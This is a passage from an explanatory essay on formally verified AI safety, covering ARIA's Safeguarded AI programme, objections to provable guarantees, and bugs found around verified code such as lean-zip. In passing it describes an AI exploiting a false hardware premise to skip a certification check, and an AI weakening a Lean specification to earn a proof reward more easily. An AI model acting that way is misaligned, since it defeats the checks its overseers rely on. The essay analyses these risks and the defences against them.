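The objection defeats Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that hardware could make a violation "provably physically impossible". A chip's circuits may be proved to refuse uncertified programs under a model that assumes a steady power supply. Someone who disturbs the supply at the right moment might still make the chip skip the check. An AI that finds a false premise like this one can exploit it without having to prove a false theorem.

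Fetzer's objection is much weaker against a claim like the one about the braking car. With the theorem, an engineer no longer has to worry about every combination of speed, distance and timing, and can concentrate on testing each of a short list of premises, such as the brakes' strength and the sensor error.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. This reply seems sufficient for the machines in use today, because a car is far more likely to crash because of an optimistic value of b than because Newton's laws fail at 20 m/s.

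### Incomplete science and unknown starting states

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises a more practical problem. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could work from. Dickson argues that even with such rules, software could rarely get models and data about the initial conditions that are accurate enough to derive strong guarantees.

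How much the initial conditions matter depends on the system. If a small error in the measured starting state doubles every second, measuring that state a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only about ten seconds. In the thermostat's closed loop, an error halves every minute, so the exact starting temperature hardly matters. The braking theorem also doesn't require an exact starting position, only enough room to stop. The problem Dickson raises about initial conditions is therefore serious for long-range prediction, but a controller with good feedback can often avoid it.

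Missing scientific rules are harder to work around. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design software to produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling the biology for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

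Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. They propose inferring those facts from data and modeling the remaining uncertainty cautiously.

A cautious model works for the car because engineers know the worst case well enough to set a useful limit. The brakes might deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6, which adds 17 m to the stopping distance. For a new molecule, a cautious model has to allow for every toxic effect that science can't rule out. If death is one of them, the verifier has to reject every new molecule, including every useful drug, so Dickson's objection rules out usefulness here as well as certainty.

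A narrower specification would make the proof feasible again. For instance, a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes a sequence from a given list. That proof is about software, so it needs no model of the body. But it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so the machine would be safer, though not in the sense that Tegmark and Omohundro promise.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, whereas a plan needs only one route that works, and the planner can correct it along the way. The AI's knowledge could also be spread across billions of network weights, in a form that no verifier can use.

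Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that any approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is the best reason to write a contract even when nobody can prove that it holds. Stating the beliefs doesn't make them more accurate. Runtime monitors can detect some false ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that monitors can check. But a monitor may raise the alarm too late, as on the wet road.

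Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he also objects that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A company that restricted itself to provable systems could lose customers to one that didn't. Proving a theorem can't resolve this objection, because it concerns whether people would adopt the method.

### What ARIA's programme changed

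The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice, a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director.

The original plan had three strands. The first would build mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In the second, a machine-learning team with £18 million in funding would develop AI that could use those tools. The third, on applications, would demonstrate the results on physical systems. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for the applications strand.

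In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed, and the £18 million went to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team.

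ARIA then moved the applications strand towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems. The nine existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

The new programme director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives a political reason for the change as well as a technical one. The first plan aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with its software. It still plans to address power grids, transport and medical devices later.

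Some of the theoretical work is closely related to the proofs about control. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of the researchers behind Vehicle, co-leads another project that ARIA lists. The plan is for the theory teams to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

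In 2026, ARIA also chose eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In a further call, ARIA asks for components with machine-checked security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. The newsletter article *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the aim as finding out whether AI can make formal proof practical for critical software in industry.

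ARIA's stated reasons do not include physical world models being infeasible, but the programme hasn't shown that they are feasible either. By concentrating on software, it has postponed the harder half of the original proposal, which requires someone to specify what a power grid or a hospital might do.

### Bugs around verified code

Cybersecurity is the easier place to start because software follows exact rules. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers. One of the systems was a helicopter with people on board. Verified software can still fail, and researchers have studied closely where it does.

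In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run on several computers at once and have machine-checked proofs, though not in Lean. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong results.

The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that they searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols (quoted in Faria, 2017).

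MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* add that a specification can promise too little or too much, and mention whether it guarantees that a request runs at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank to withdraw £100, gets no reply because the network is slow, and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't rule out running the same request twice, a program can withdraw £200 and still satisfy it.

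A Lean program gave a similar result in 2026. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent look for faults. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software a stream of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified Lean code but found two bugs elsewhere.

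One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives, and it allowed the denial-of-service attack. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, while an ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the file's actual size.

The other was the memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, and it computed the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then wrote the file's data past the end of them. Such an error can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory.

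According to release notes from Lean (2026), version 4.29.1 fixed the runtime on 14 April so that such requests end in an out-of-memory error. That is a good outcome for a program that unpacks files, but if the program were steering a car, its stopping suddenly could also be dangerous, and the engineer would need a proof or a test of what the car does next.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the proofs. Lean prevents many memory errors common in C, even in programs with no proofs, and the experiment had no unverified Lean version of zlib for comparison. The post mentions an older study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization steps.

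In all these cases, the faults were at the boundary of what someone had proved. A controller for a physical machine depends on far more outside its proof than a compression program does, including its sensors, its motors, the road and the weather. Nobody can test these physical conditions with 105 million altered inputs overnight, as is possible with software.

### When AI writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon write proofs that people find too laborious to write. This prediction has largely held. Examples include lean-zip, LLM2Cert's certificates, and a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in 2026. According to Trail of Bits, that proof has 13 million lines.

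Nobody has to read the 13 million lines if the kernel is sound. The statement is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a reader can compare that with the Lean version in a minute. A specification for a car or a hospital has many more definitions, and there is no centuries-old statement to compare them with. As proofs become easier to produce, judging the statements therefore becomes a larger share of the work. Ammann likewise writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

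The lean-zip theorem, that decompression undoes compression, would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that files get smaller or that other programs can open them. Lean's developers report that the agents' version passed zlib's test suite, which covers some of what the theorem leaves out.

The statement also changed within a few months, though "proved correct" describes both versions. The version in the blog post covered data of less than 1 gigabyte, while the one Lean's developers presented in June covers any data up to a limit the caller chooses.

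Errors in a statement can be much harder to see. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to formalize "after every alarm, the car brakes within one second", and gets

```lean
∀ t, alarm t → ∃ s, s ≤ t + 1 ∧ brakes s
```

This statement omits the condition `t ≤ s`, which is easy to overlook, so it doesn't require the braking to come after the alarm. A car that braked once as it left the garage would satisfy it even if it never braked again. Lean would accept a proof of the faulty version, and an AI whose only goal was to finish the task might find that proof first because it is easier.

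Dalrymple argues in the interview that a proof checker gives AI developers a training signal that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. However, the proof only has to cover the cases in the statement. If a model also writes the statement, it can earn the same reward by weakening it, which is why LLM2Cert locks the statement first.

The engineer can catch the mistake by describing behaviour that the specification should reject, then trying to prove in Lean that the specification rejects it. For the car that braked only in the garage, this proof fails, and the failure points to the missing condition. The method works only for bad behaviour that someone thinks of. Ammann wants AI tools that suggest edge cases and hidden assumptions for people to judge, but treats this as research still to be done.

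It would help to know how often a language model's formal statement matches what a person meant. LLM2Cert's success rate doesn't measure this, because people had already written the equations and safety conditions for its systems. Zhang judged in November 2025 that models couldn't reliably formalize theorems, and models have improved considerably since. In a March 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list, S. K. Lahiri still called formalizing intent a "grand challenge".

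Some of the judgement in writing a specification concerns acceptable risk rather than language. A specification that limits the chance of a collision to one in a million stops includes a decision about how much risk pedestrians should bear, made without their involvement. Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected could help set such limits. Once they have agreed on a number, a language model can translate it into Lean.
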